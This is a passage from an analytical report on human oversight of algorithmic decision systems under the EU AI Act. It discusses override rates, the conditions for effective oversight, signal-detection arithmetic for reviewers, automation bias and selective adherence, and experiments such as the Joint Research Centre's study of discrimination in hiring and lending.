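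The guidelines were still not final in late November, although the consultation had closed in July, according to Legal 500. Even the final text will not be binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the rule on profiling is in the Act itself, so a CV-scoring company has little to gain by waiting for the guidelines.

### What an override rate can show

Two European systems often serve as examples of empty human review. Job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could get, and staff could change the profile. In Spain, police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again, and officers can adjust the result. The override rates usually reported are about 0.6% for Poland and 5% for VioGén. Both figures still need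 checking against the original statistics, including the period they cover and what counted as a change. By most accounts, Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019 and Spain has moved to a revised version, VioGén 2, so the rates would describe earlier practice.

The share of errors that reviewers correct cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate, and this limit is useful even if the rates are only roughly right. Suppose software assigns 10,000 profiles, of which 2,000 (20%) are wrong, and staff override 60 (0.6%). Even if every override corrects a mistake, staff have corrected only 3% of the errors, and 1,940 people keep the wrong profile.

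| Share of outputs that are wrong | Most errors corrected at 0.6% overrides | Most errors corrected at 5% overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 25% |
| 5% | 12% | 100% |
| 1% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are upper limits. If 20 of the 60 changes replaced a correct profile with a wrong one, staff would have corrected 40 errors and added 20, a net improvement of only 1%.

The 20% is an assumption, and without a real error rate, a low override rate does not prove rubber-stamping. If only 0.5% of the profiles were wrong, staff who changed 0.6% could have caught every error. Reviewers can also study a file carefully and agree with the output. A counsellor can also affect the profile before there is an output to override, through the way she records a person's answers in the software. The override rate does not include this influence, although it may matter more than any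 later correction.

A high override rate doesn't prove good review either. Two job centres could each change 5% of their profiles, one by finding the mistakes and the other almost at random. Telling them apart requires knowing how often staff override wrong outputs and how often they override correct ones. Experiments on automation bias can measure both because the researchers know the right answers.

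Sometimes the error rate is known well enough for the override rate to show that reviewers are missing most errors. If five out of six passenger matches are false, officers who rejected only 0.6% of all matches would correct less than 1% of the errors. Careful reading of the files could not explain that result. Errors in the Polish profiles are harder to define, since there may be no later event that shows which kind of help an unemployed person should have received.

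### Green's argument against oversight rules

In 2022 Ben Green published *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, an attack on the idea that a human reviewer makes a government algorithm acceptable. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote its central claims. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments allow algorithms in important decisions on the condition that people oversee them.
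2. The condition protects the public only if those people can oversee the algorithms effectively.
3. There is no empirical evidence that such oversight brings the promised improvement.
4. The condition nevertheless appears to satisfy legal and philosophical principles.
5. Agencies can therefore adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm.

Green concludes that oversight rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". If he is right, requiring human review that doesn't work may be worse than having no rule, because the requirement helps a bad system gain approval.

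The argument depends mostly on its third step, which Wilson and colleagues support with a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies. In that review, combinations of humans and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, and decision tasks showed losses. But the combination brought gains where the AI did not outperform the humans, so the evidence does not show that human involvement is useless everywhere. It does suggest that when an agency buys an algorithm because it outperforms its staff, those staff may make the algorithm's decisions worse. Average accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because a reviewer could lower it slightly and still stop a few very harmful mistakes.

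Baum and Laux's account supports a reply to the second and third steps. On their account, someone who clicks "approve" without judgement is not an overseer at all, and Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. An agency whose reviewer does this has broken the rule, so the fault lies with the agency rather than the rule. This reply fits the law's wording, but in practice it depends on someone checking whether the reviewer is effective. Until then, an ineffective reviewer gives the agency the same legal protection as an effective one.

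The fourth step is also weaker for high-risk systems under the AI Act than for the policies Green had in mind. Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, and the Act's requirements on data and accuracy apply alongside oversight. A human reviewer alone therefore does not make a bad system lawful. Green's argument is stronger against Article 22 of the GDPR, because human involvement can take a decision outside that article's prohibition. The passenger-data ruling comes closest to what he describes, because human review helped the system survive the legal challenge even though most of its matches were false.

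The fifth step requires a difficult comparison with what agencies would do without an oversight rule. They might adopt the same algorithms, and an affected person would then not have even a weak reviewer to turn to. The rule does harm only if it leads officials to accept algorithms they would otherwise have refused, or draws attention away from fixing them. Both seem likely in some cases, but how often they happen is an empirical question and may well differ between a city council that needs public approval and a police force that does not.

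When a company or agency uses "human in the loop" to present a system in the best possible light without disclosing its possible downsides, Wilson and colleagues call it humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They would prefer to drop the loop metaphor for such decisions. A remotely controlled robot has a real loop because its sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back, whereas a benefit decision does not normally return to the sources of its data. Baum and Laux keep the terms but define them more strictly, which is probably more realistic now that the words are so common. Either way, Wilson and colleagues advise asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether there is evidence for it. A software company that advertises its CV filter as "human in the loop" should be able to say how many of the 360 rejections a recruiter read and how many she changed.

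## The conditions for effective oversight

A recruiter could read every rejection and still correct none of the mistakes. Article 14 requires providers to make effective oversight possible, but it does not define an effective overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes risk reduction as the purpose of oversight and argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access (enough knowledge of her situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

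### How a welfare office can fail each condition

In a hypothetical welfare office, an AI system reads applications for housing benefit and recommends granting or refusing each one. A caseworker makes the formal decision and is responsible for catching the system's mistakes.

An overseer has causal power if her actions can make a relevant difference to the outcome. She loses this power if a manager must countersign every override and always restores the system's answer. Sterz and colleagues call such an override a pseudo-option, and distinguish it from a real but unattractive option, such as an override that works but requires half an hour of paperwork.

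The Polish job centres seem to have offered counsellors little more than pseudo-options. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors data protection in the EU's own institutions. The very low override rate in Poland may therefore reflect pressure from managers as much as the counsellors' judgement.

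Epistemic access requires the overseer to know enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Suppose the system has read last year's payslip by mistake, and the screen shows only "refuse: income above limit". The caseworker knows the income rule and can override the refusal, but has no reason to suspect that the income figure is wrong. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) covers interpreting a system's output but doesn't mention its input, where this mistake occurred.

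Overload mainly threatens self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and follow through. A caseworker with 120 files a day has four minutes for each, and by mid-afternoon she may be reading little besides the proposed decision. Overload also reduces epistemic access, since four minutes may be too short to find the payslip. Too little work can also weaken self-control, because people's minds wander when they watch a system that almost never fails.

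A caseworker with fitting intentions wants to reduce risks and gives proper weight to the interests of everyone involved. An office can undermine these intentions by ranking staff by how many files they close. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared the income that welfare recipients had declared with tax data and issued debt notices when the two differed. According to the EDPS, staff in theory had the power and understanding to overrule the notices, but management prioritised volume over accuracy, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS treats this as a failure of intentions, which is a little unfair to the employees because management set the targets.

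Even a sensible rule can distort overseers' intentions. For example, caseworkers who must file a report after each override may accept a refusal they believe is wrong because they cannot put their reasons into words. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) states that designers may be unable to prevent poor oversight by people with conflicting interests, but suggests that motivating work makes fitting intentions more likely.

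The law covers these conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues find that Article 14(4) reflects causal power, knowledge and self-control, and Article 26(2) reflects knowledge and causal power, but almost nothing directly corresponds to fitting intentions. An office could therefore satisfy most of the wording while rewarding its staff for ignoring problems.

Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" knowledge but do not specify how much, because the amount differs between settings. An office may learn that its caseworkers knew too little only after they miss errors. The four conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails than for predicting whether it will work. They do help identify remedies that won't work, such as more training for a caseworker whose manager reverses all her overrides.

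### Two layers and three kinds of oversight

The caseworker does not have to do all the oversight herself. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as an arrangement of people, tools and rules, and distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. In the welfare office, the task layer consists of the decisions on housing benefit claims, the AI system, the caseworkers who use it, and the office's deadlines and procedures. The oversight layer consists of the people who monitor the task layer and can step in, together with their tools, time and authority.

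The deadlines are part of the task layer, so overseers can change them as well as the software. If caseworkers accept every proposal because they have only four minutes per file, retraining the model will not help, but hiring more caseworkers might. The layers describe roles, so one person can work in both. For example, a caseworker might decide a claim with the system's help and then report that the system keeps misreading payslips.

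Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer further into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. The table applies their division to the welfare office.

| Kind of oversight | Who might do it | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Caseworker | One proposed decision, before it takes effect | Change it or hold it back |
| Systemic | Data analyst, with the provider's developers | Thousands of decisions over weeks or months | Retrain the system, move a threshold, change the workflow |
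| Compliance | Legal or data protection officer | Complaints and logs, compared with legal duties | Order changes or suspend the system |

In all three, people monitor the task, assess the risk, decide whether to intervene, and carry out that decision. They can also report problems they can't fix themselves. The caseworker who finds three misread payslips in a week can correct those three decisions and report the fault to the developers, since only they can correct the software that reads the payslips.

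Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, which Gaube and colleagues rank by how demanding they are. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, the system might stop at an application with undocumented income and pass it to the caseworker. The EDPS warns against assuming that handover is automatic, because a system can register high uncertainty and still continue if nobody has built a mechanism to stop it.

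Error detection is harder because the caseworker has to find a wrong refusal that the system presents as routine. Synergy also requires her to leave correct outputs unchanged. At its best, synergy produces complementarity, where the human and AI together decide better than either does alone.

The paper includes a template for documenting such an arrangement and applies it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, the template revealed that two formally designated overseers might each rely on the other to act. This example shows that the template can expose gaps in an arrangement on paper, but not that organisations that fill it in cause less harm.

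### Discrimination that no single file reveals

In the earlier fraud example, the system flagged 15% of honest minority applicants, or 210 people, compared with about 3% of other honest applicants. A caseworker who opens one of those 210 files sees a high score and perhaps some odd-looking receipts. If the system had flagged both groups at the lower rate, it would still have flagged about 40 of the honest minority applicants. The disparity therefore accounts for about 170 flags, but nobody can tell which ones by reading the files.

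The caseworker may notice that at least a third of her flagged files come from the minority. To judge whether that is too many, she would need to know that the minority makes up only a seventh of honest applicants, which she cannot learn from the flagged files. An analyst with data on all 10,000 applications could calculate that share in a few minutes. This is why Gaube and colleagues give group fairness as an example of longer-term oversight, which often uses aggregate data from many decisions.

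Preventing unequal rates of investigation also requires changing the system or the way the office uses it. Even if caseworkers clear all 210 honest minority applicants, the office will have investigated that group at about five times the rate of everyone else.

Offices with too many decisions to review often examine a sample instead. The EDPS warns that harm may already have happened before the review, and that errors in cases outside the sample go uncorrected. It recommends samples that cover different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

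*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that identifies potentially unfair individual outputs so that a person can check them. In the welfare office, it might alert the caseworker if an almost identical application with a different nationality would have received a much lower score. The monitor could miss other discrimination. If members of a minority move house more often, a system that penalises frequent changes of address may flag them far more often, even if it gives the same score to applications that differ only in nationality.

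### Oversight as signal detection

The caseworker has to catch the AI system's errors without "correcting" outputs that were right. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present. Here, the signal is an error by the AI system. An overseer's sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Her response bias is how readily she reports an error, which depends on how much evidence she demands.

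Suppose the system gives 1,000 yes/no answers and 100 are wrong. The caseworker corrects 60% of the wrong answers, which leaves 40 errors. She also overrides 10% of the 900 right answers, which adds 90 errors. The total is now 130, or 30 more than without her review.

Whether she helps depends on her false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that she overrides. She breaks even when she creates exactly as many errors as she corrects, which happens at 60 out of 900, or 6.7%. In general, if *p* is the share of wrong answers and *H* the share of these that she catches, the break-even false-alarm rate is

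*F* = *H* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

With *H* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.1, this gives 0.06 / 0.9, or 6.7% again. Even someone who caught every error would do harm if she overrode more than 11.1% of the right answers.

The formula implies that the more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a reviewer to reduce its errors. Suppose the provider improves the software until only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, and the caseworker works as before. She corrects 12 errors and creates 98, so the total rises from 20 to 106. Her break-even rate falls to 1.2%.

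She can also change the result by demanding more evidence before she acts, even if she gets no better at spotting errors. The next table again uses the original system with 100 errors and keeps her sensitivity constant. It is based on the standard version of the theory, in which the evidence for right and wrong answers follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width.

| Right answers she overrides | Wrong answers she catches | Errors after her review |
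|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 204 |
| 10% | 60% | 130 |
| 5% | 46% | 99 |
| 2% | 30% | 88 |
| 1% | 21% | 88 |

At this level of sensitivity, she can get the number of errors down to about 87 at best, so even a perfectly cautious caseworker would improve on the system by only 13%. A much larger improvement would require better sensitivity, for example through more relevant information or more time per file. An office that only tells its staff to "be more critical" risks moving them up the table.

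The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad, which is rarely true in welfare. Suppose all 1,000 outputs are proposals to refuse, and wrongly refusing an eligible family is three times as bad as wrongly paying an ineligible one. If a wrongful payment has a weight of 1, the 100 wrongful refusals have a combined weight of 300 before review. After the caseworker's review, 40 wrongful refusals and 90 wrongful payments remain, with a combined weight of 210. Her review therefore reduces the harm even though it increases the number of errors from 100 to 130. Her break-even false-alarm rate is now 20%, three times the earlier figure.

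If the same 1,000 outputs were all proposals to pay, her review would instead raise the weighted harm from 100 to 310, because she would stop 60 wrongful payments but refuse 90 eligible families. Her break-even rate would be 2.2%. An office with such a caseworker should have her review proposed refusals but not proposed payments.

Two studies suggest that the invented caseworker is not unusually bad. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail decisions and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Judges may have aims that the study did not measure, but those aims would not easily explain so large a share.

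In the other study, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. While the system was right 90% of the time, the participants were right only 81% of the time, so human involvement nearly doubled the error rate. When the researchers lowered the system's accuracy to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, the participants did better than the system but worse than people working without it.

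Only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned the decline without prompting, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. The experiment used a single laboratory task and an unusually steep decline, so these figures may not apply to hospitals. Still, each participant saw just ten cases at each level of accuracy, which is very few for noticing a drop from 90% to 60%. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for monitoring, since they can track a system across many patients.

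### Why incentives change when people step in

How much evidence an overseer demands depends partly on what she expects to happen if she is wrong. A natural experiment in Kentucky separates this effect from the effect of the information an algorithm provides. Judges there decided on bail after seeing whether a scoring system rated the arrested person's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended release without money bail for people at low or moderate risk. The scoring system stayed the same (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*).

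Judges now received a lenient recommendation for people with 13 points, the top of the moderate group, but none for people with 14 points, who counted as high risk. Judges became more lenient towards people just below the high-risk threshold and did not change how they treated those just above it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in such marginal cases.

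Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced for releasing a defendant who then committed a crime. Everyone can see that mistake, whereas nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done. After the new law, a judge who released someone could share the blame with the legislature. In signal detection terms, the evidence was the same as before, but judges now required less of it to release someone.

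The same mechanism could make welfare decisions harsher. Newspapers may report a payment to a fraudster, while an honest family that loses its benefit may never complain. If the system recommends refusal, the caseworker can use the recommendation to justify the choice that was already safer for her. Kentucky's recommendation was backed by law, however, and some judges may have been doing what the legislature wanted. Software from a private company might have a weaker effect.

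Scrutinising overseers more closely does not necessarily solve this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* compared judges' behaviour before and after contested elections. Judges who faced re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Public attention made the judges follow the algorithm more often, but misconduct by defendants before trial hardly changed, so there was no obvious gain in safety.

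### Responsibility without control

When a system with a human overseer causes harm, the overseer is the easiest person to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

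Under the definition by Sterz and colleagues, this is unfair. They hold that people are morally responsible for something if they have causal power, sufficient knowledge and self-control with respect to it. These are three of the four conditions for effective oversight, and the fourth is fitting intentions, so effective overseers are also morally responsible. A caseworker who could not see the misread payslip lacked the knowledge she needed both to be an effective safeguard and to be responsible for the error. Responsibility can also be shared. A manager who knew about the misread payslips and could have stopped the system is responsible too.

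People's own sense of responsibility also seems to depend on having a real choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in a simulated drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those with one. This suggests that an office cannot make caseworkers feel responsible just by having them sign decisions they had no real power to change. It does not settle who deserves blame, because the finding concerns how people feel.

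Real cases are often less clear-cut than the metaphor. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The EDPS reports that US investigators blamed her distraction but also criticised Uber for doing too little to ensure she was paying attention. She could have braked, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But her inattention was a foreseeable result of Uber asking her to watch a car that mostly drove itself. The EDPS recommends that after a failure, organisations ask why their procedures and alerts did not support the overseer, rather than why the overseer did not prevent the failure.

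### What eight tutors disliked about oversight work

Most experiments on oversight last an hour or two, while real overseers do the job for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

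The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did the work. They complained that it was repetitive, that it cut them off from the students, and that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. One tutor called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". For most of the period the feedback changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first.

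In the ninth week, the researchers added several features, including a filter for choosing conversations, a page for sharing them with other tutors, and an inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback. They also revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect the tutors' written feedback. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page, and all but one reported a greater sense of mastery, but they remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot give overseers a sense of impact unless their interventions visibly reach the system or the people it affects.

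The tutors also had no common standard for what counted as a mistake. One tutor realised they had objected to something in one conversation and to its opposite in another. This illustrates Langer and colleagues' argument that someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can measure how well overseers detect unfairness. An interface can display the standard, but the organisation has to set it. If a welfare office tells caseworkers to override "unreasonable" refusals without saying what is unreasonable, each caseworker has to set their own standard.

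The study was small, the tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, and a poor answer about statistics is much less serious than losing a benefit. Higher stakes might make the work feel more meaningful, but they would not make the hundredth nearly identical file more interesting. A caseworker who never learns what happened to the families whose refusals she overturned would also have the tutors' problem.

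### Twelve assumptions that the EDPS calls flawed

The EDPS lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. Five are that the overseer has the authority to decide, has working means to override the system, knows what to do, is able to do it, and has fitting intentions. These five resemble the conditions of Sterz and colleagues, on whose work the EDPS draws. Two more are that the system will operate only in the conditions it was built for and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.

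The remaining five concern the combination of human and machine:

- Automation does not influence human judgement.
- A decision is not automated if a human supervises the system.
- Humans and machines work better together.
- Transparency and explanations improve oversight.
- Oversight can help to address the system's shortcomings.

On the second of these, the EDPS advises organisations to presume that a process is automated if staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and to treat the system as if it were operating alone. The welfare office would then ask whether the system's refusals would be acceptable if no caseworker looked at them. The EDPS does not present this advice as an interpretation of the law, so it does not settle when a decision is "solely" automated under the GDPR.

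Some items on the list are too sweeping. The EDPS itself later recommends that systems explain their decisions, so it must be objecting to the belief that explanations are enough. It is also odd to call the last assumption flawed when Article 14(2) expects oversight to deal with the risks that remain after other safeguards are applied. In support, the EDPS argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that organisations may neglect testing because they expect a person to catch the errors.

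The arithmetic supports that argument. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a caseworker who catches 60% of the errors and never overrides a correct answer still leaves 120 errors. The better system in the earlier example made 100 errors without any review.

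## Over-reliance, under-reliance and selective reliance

In the earlier calculation, the caseworker left 40 of the system's 100 wrong answers in place and overrode 90 correct ones. Those totals show how much harm she does, but not why she makes these errors. The remedy depends on whether she trusts the software too much, too little, or only when its answer matches what she already believes.

### How to tell the three patterns apart

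*Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes two forms of over-reliance, or automation bias. In an omission error, a person fails to notice that the system has gone wrong. In a commission error, the person follows the system without considering information that contradicts it. In algorithm aversion, the opposite tendency, people discount an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are, and they forgive its mistakes less readily than a human's. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prior beliefs, such as a stereotype about a group, and resisting it otherwise.

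Suppose a recruiter believes that people with career breaks make unreliable managers. The CV filter's outputs then fall into four groups, depending on whether they are correct and whether they fit her belief. The table shows how often four hypothetical recruiters would follow the filter if the groups were equally large.

| Recruiter | Right, fits belief | Right, conflicts with belief | Wrong, fits belief | Wrong, conflicts with belief | All outputs |
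|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliant | 97% | 97% | 93% | 93% | 95% |
| Under-reliant | 55% | 55% | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Selective | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Fairly appropriate | 95% | 95% | 55% | 55% | 75% |

The last two recruiters both override 25% of outputs. But the selective recruiter lets through 95% of the wrong outputs that fit her belief, including undeserved low scores for people with career breaks. An employer that measures only how often she overrides right outputs and how often she overrides wrong ones would see that she cannot tell them apart, but not which applicants her mistakes harm.

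Blaming automation for over-reliance also requires a comparison with how people respond to human advice. The over-reliant recruiter might defer just as readily to a colleague, in which case her problem is deference to advice in general. Aversion to AI advice may likewise be general, since some people ignore everybody's advice.

According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the type of task and the level of automation indicate whether automation bias or algorithm aversion will dominate. An organisation can still have both problems, for example if its recruiters accept scores on routine files without checking them but distrust every score on unusual files.

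### Stereotypes about teachers and defendants

In experiments published in 2023, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias.

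The second experiment confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. They also did this when the advice came from a human expert, with no significant difference between the two sources, so a warning about over-reliance on machines would not address the problem.

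A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the officials may also have recognised the experiment's purpose and adjusted their answers.

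Green and Chen looked at American decisions on releasing defendants before trial. They recruited 554 laypeople online and showed each 25 profiles from a set of 500 real defendants, whose later behaviour was known. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would be rearrested or miss a court date. Some participants also saw a risk assessment tool's estimate.

Participants did better with the tool's estimates than without them, but still worse than the tool alone. Without the estimates, they wrongly rated 17.7% of the defendants who caused no trouble as likely to cause trouble. With the estimates, they wrongly rated 14.8%, compared with 10.1% for the tool alone. Participants could not judge how accurate the tool was, and the more confident they were in their own estimates, the worse they did.

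To measure the tool's influence on estimates about a given defendant, Green and Chen used the formula

*I* = (*t* − *c*) / (*r* − *c*),

where *c* is the average estimate of people without the tool, *t* is the average estimate of people with it, and *r* is the tool's own estimate. If people alone say 30%, the tool says 50% and people with the tool say 42%, the influence is 12/20, or 0.6. The actual average was 0.61.

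When the tool's risk estimate was lower than the unaided estimate, its influence was about the same for black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was greater for black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54), a relative difference of 25.9%. Participants also gave a higher estimate than the tool in 30% of cases with a black defendant and 22% of cases with a white defendant.

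The difference is smaller than the 25.9% figure suggests. The tool raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This gap was not statistically significant, although a finer analysis of individual estimates found a significant one. Part of the difference arose because participants raised their estimates for people with many earlier convictions, counting again something the tool had already taken into account and that was more common among the black defendants. Once the analysis controlled for such factors, race did not significantly explain why participants departed from the tool's estimates.

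None of the participants was a judge, and a real judge would know more about each defendant. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk on this work and a related lending experiment, also reports that people became more risk-averse when they saw algorithmic risk assessments.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment with 1,411 professionals

The largest experiment on issues close to those the AI Act addresses comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or retail banking in Italy and Germany. Their shorter conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, differs from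 the longer report on one important result.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. For the hiring scenario, applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they could receive a loan of 100 points that would grow to 300, and they decided how much of it to give back. The researchers then trained AI systems on these results, so the professionals later judged real applicants with the help of real predictions.

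Each professional chose between two applicants, twelve times in a row, knowing their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The interview score came from a short questionnaire on motivation and confidence. Professionals earned more if the people they chose solved more sums or repaid more money. The researchers assigned them to three conditions:

- 460 decided without AI.
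- 474 saw the recommendations of a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality.
- 477 saw the recommendations of a "generic" AI, which used both and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans.

The screen also showed an explanation of each recommendation. A technique called LIME estimated how much each characteristic had raised or lowered the AI's prediction, and the professionals saw these estimates as grades from two minus signs to two plus signs, with an overall grade at the bottom. The generic AI's discrimination was therefore visible to the professionals, who could see a plus beside "male" and a minus beside "female".

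Even when the AI gave one applicant a much better overall grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, contrary to what the researchers expected. The next table compares what their choices achieved with what they would have achieved by following every recommendation.

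| Condition | Loan points repaid: chosen applicants | Loan points repaid: recommended applicants | Correct sums: chosen applicants | Correct sums: recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The professionals who worked alone did not do significantly better than random choice, and access to an AI did not improve their results.

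### Effects on gender and nationality bias

Regression estimates imply that, without AI, the professionals chose a woman over an otherwise comparable man about 54% of the time, an advantage slightly larger than the effect of one step up in the interview score. This advantage came from the hiring decisions, since the bankers did not discriminate by gender. The estimates also imply that German professionals chose an Italian over a comparable German about 44% of the time, while Italian professionals had almost no preference.

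With the fair AI, the advantage for women disappeared. The generic AI's effect is less clear. According to the conference paper, it turned the bias against men into a bias against women. The results section of the longer report describes only a fall in bias against men, with a reversal just among male professionals. The gender grades themselves had only a marginal influence. It seems safest to conclude that the generic AI removed the women's advantage and may have reversed it among male professionals.

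The result on nationality is firmer. The generic AI made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not reduce the Germans' preference for Germans. Under-reliance therefore does not protect against a discriminatory system, since the professionals ignored most of the advice and still took on some of its bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The professionals did rely too little on the AI if the aim was to earn money. But no group received the same advice from a human expert, so the experiment cannot show whether they distrusted algorithms in particular. They also never learned how their chosen applicants had performed, so they could not discover that the AI's assessments were better than their own.

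The researchers also write that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them, which would be selective adherence. The data support this only weakly. Professionals favoured the kinds of applicants they had said they preferred, but just as strongly without AI as with it. If they had used the AI selectively, their preferences should have mattered more when they had advice to pick from. The longer report is also inconsistent about nationality, describing the generic AI's effect as stronger among Italians and later as stronger among Germans.

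### Interviews, and the experiment's limits

Thirteen of the professionals were later interviewed for an hour each. They were mostly positive about using AI to process data, but thought they were better than AI at judging individual cases and "soft" qualities such as performance in an interview. They wanted to know how their decisions had turned out and when they should override a recommendation. Most did not know whether their employer had an organised way of preventing discrimination by AI.

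They also tended to put the employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. One of them said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." This is a problem of intentions, one of the four conditions for effective oversight. An overseer who thinks that way may fully understand a discriminatory recommendation and still accept it.

The tasks were artificial, since recruiters rarely hire people to add up numbers and a real file contains far more than six characteristics. The participants recognised some of their work in the set-up but criticised the choice of characteristics and the format of the recommendations. They may also have taken less care than they would at work, because only a few euros were at stake and they had no contact with the applicants.

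The labels are a more serious limitation. The researchers told the professionals that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, a warning no software company would put on its product. This may have lowered reliance on the generic AI, so a system with hidden bias could do more damage. The "fair" label was also overstated. The researchers first tried to correct for bias in the training data, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality together, so they removed both. The fair AI still used income, which can carry some of the same information, yet the researchers told the professionals that relying on it would keep them from discriminating.

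No direct replication of the experiment seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the nationality effect in particular deserves another test.

### Whether awareness or training helps

The labels also make the experiment a rough test of the effect of awareness. The professionals read that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, and were asked a comprehension question about it. They then followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair AI, and rated it no less fair. How much they said they had relied on the AI was unrelated to how often they had followed it. However, they were made aware of a flaw in the system, and awareness of one's own tendency to over-rely might have a different effect.

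Green and Chen's participants, in contrast, could generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced them, but not whether it had improved their estimates. A recruiter may therefore know that she relies on the CV filter without knowing whether she should. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the Joint Research Centre's work, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would be more informative to her than a general warning.

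*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of training. It found that cadets at the United States Military Academy were less susceptible to automation bias than the general public, and it concludes that training in decision-making and in AI can reduce the risk. But the academy also selects its students, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of its teaching from that of its admissions. A trial that randomly assigned people to training would be more convincing.

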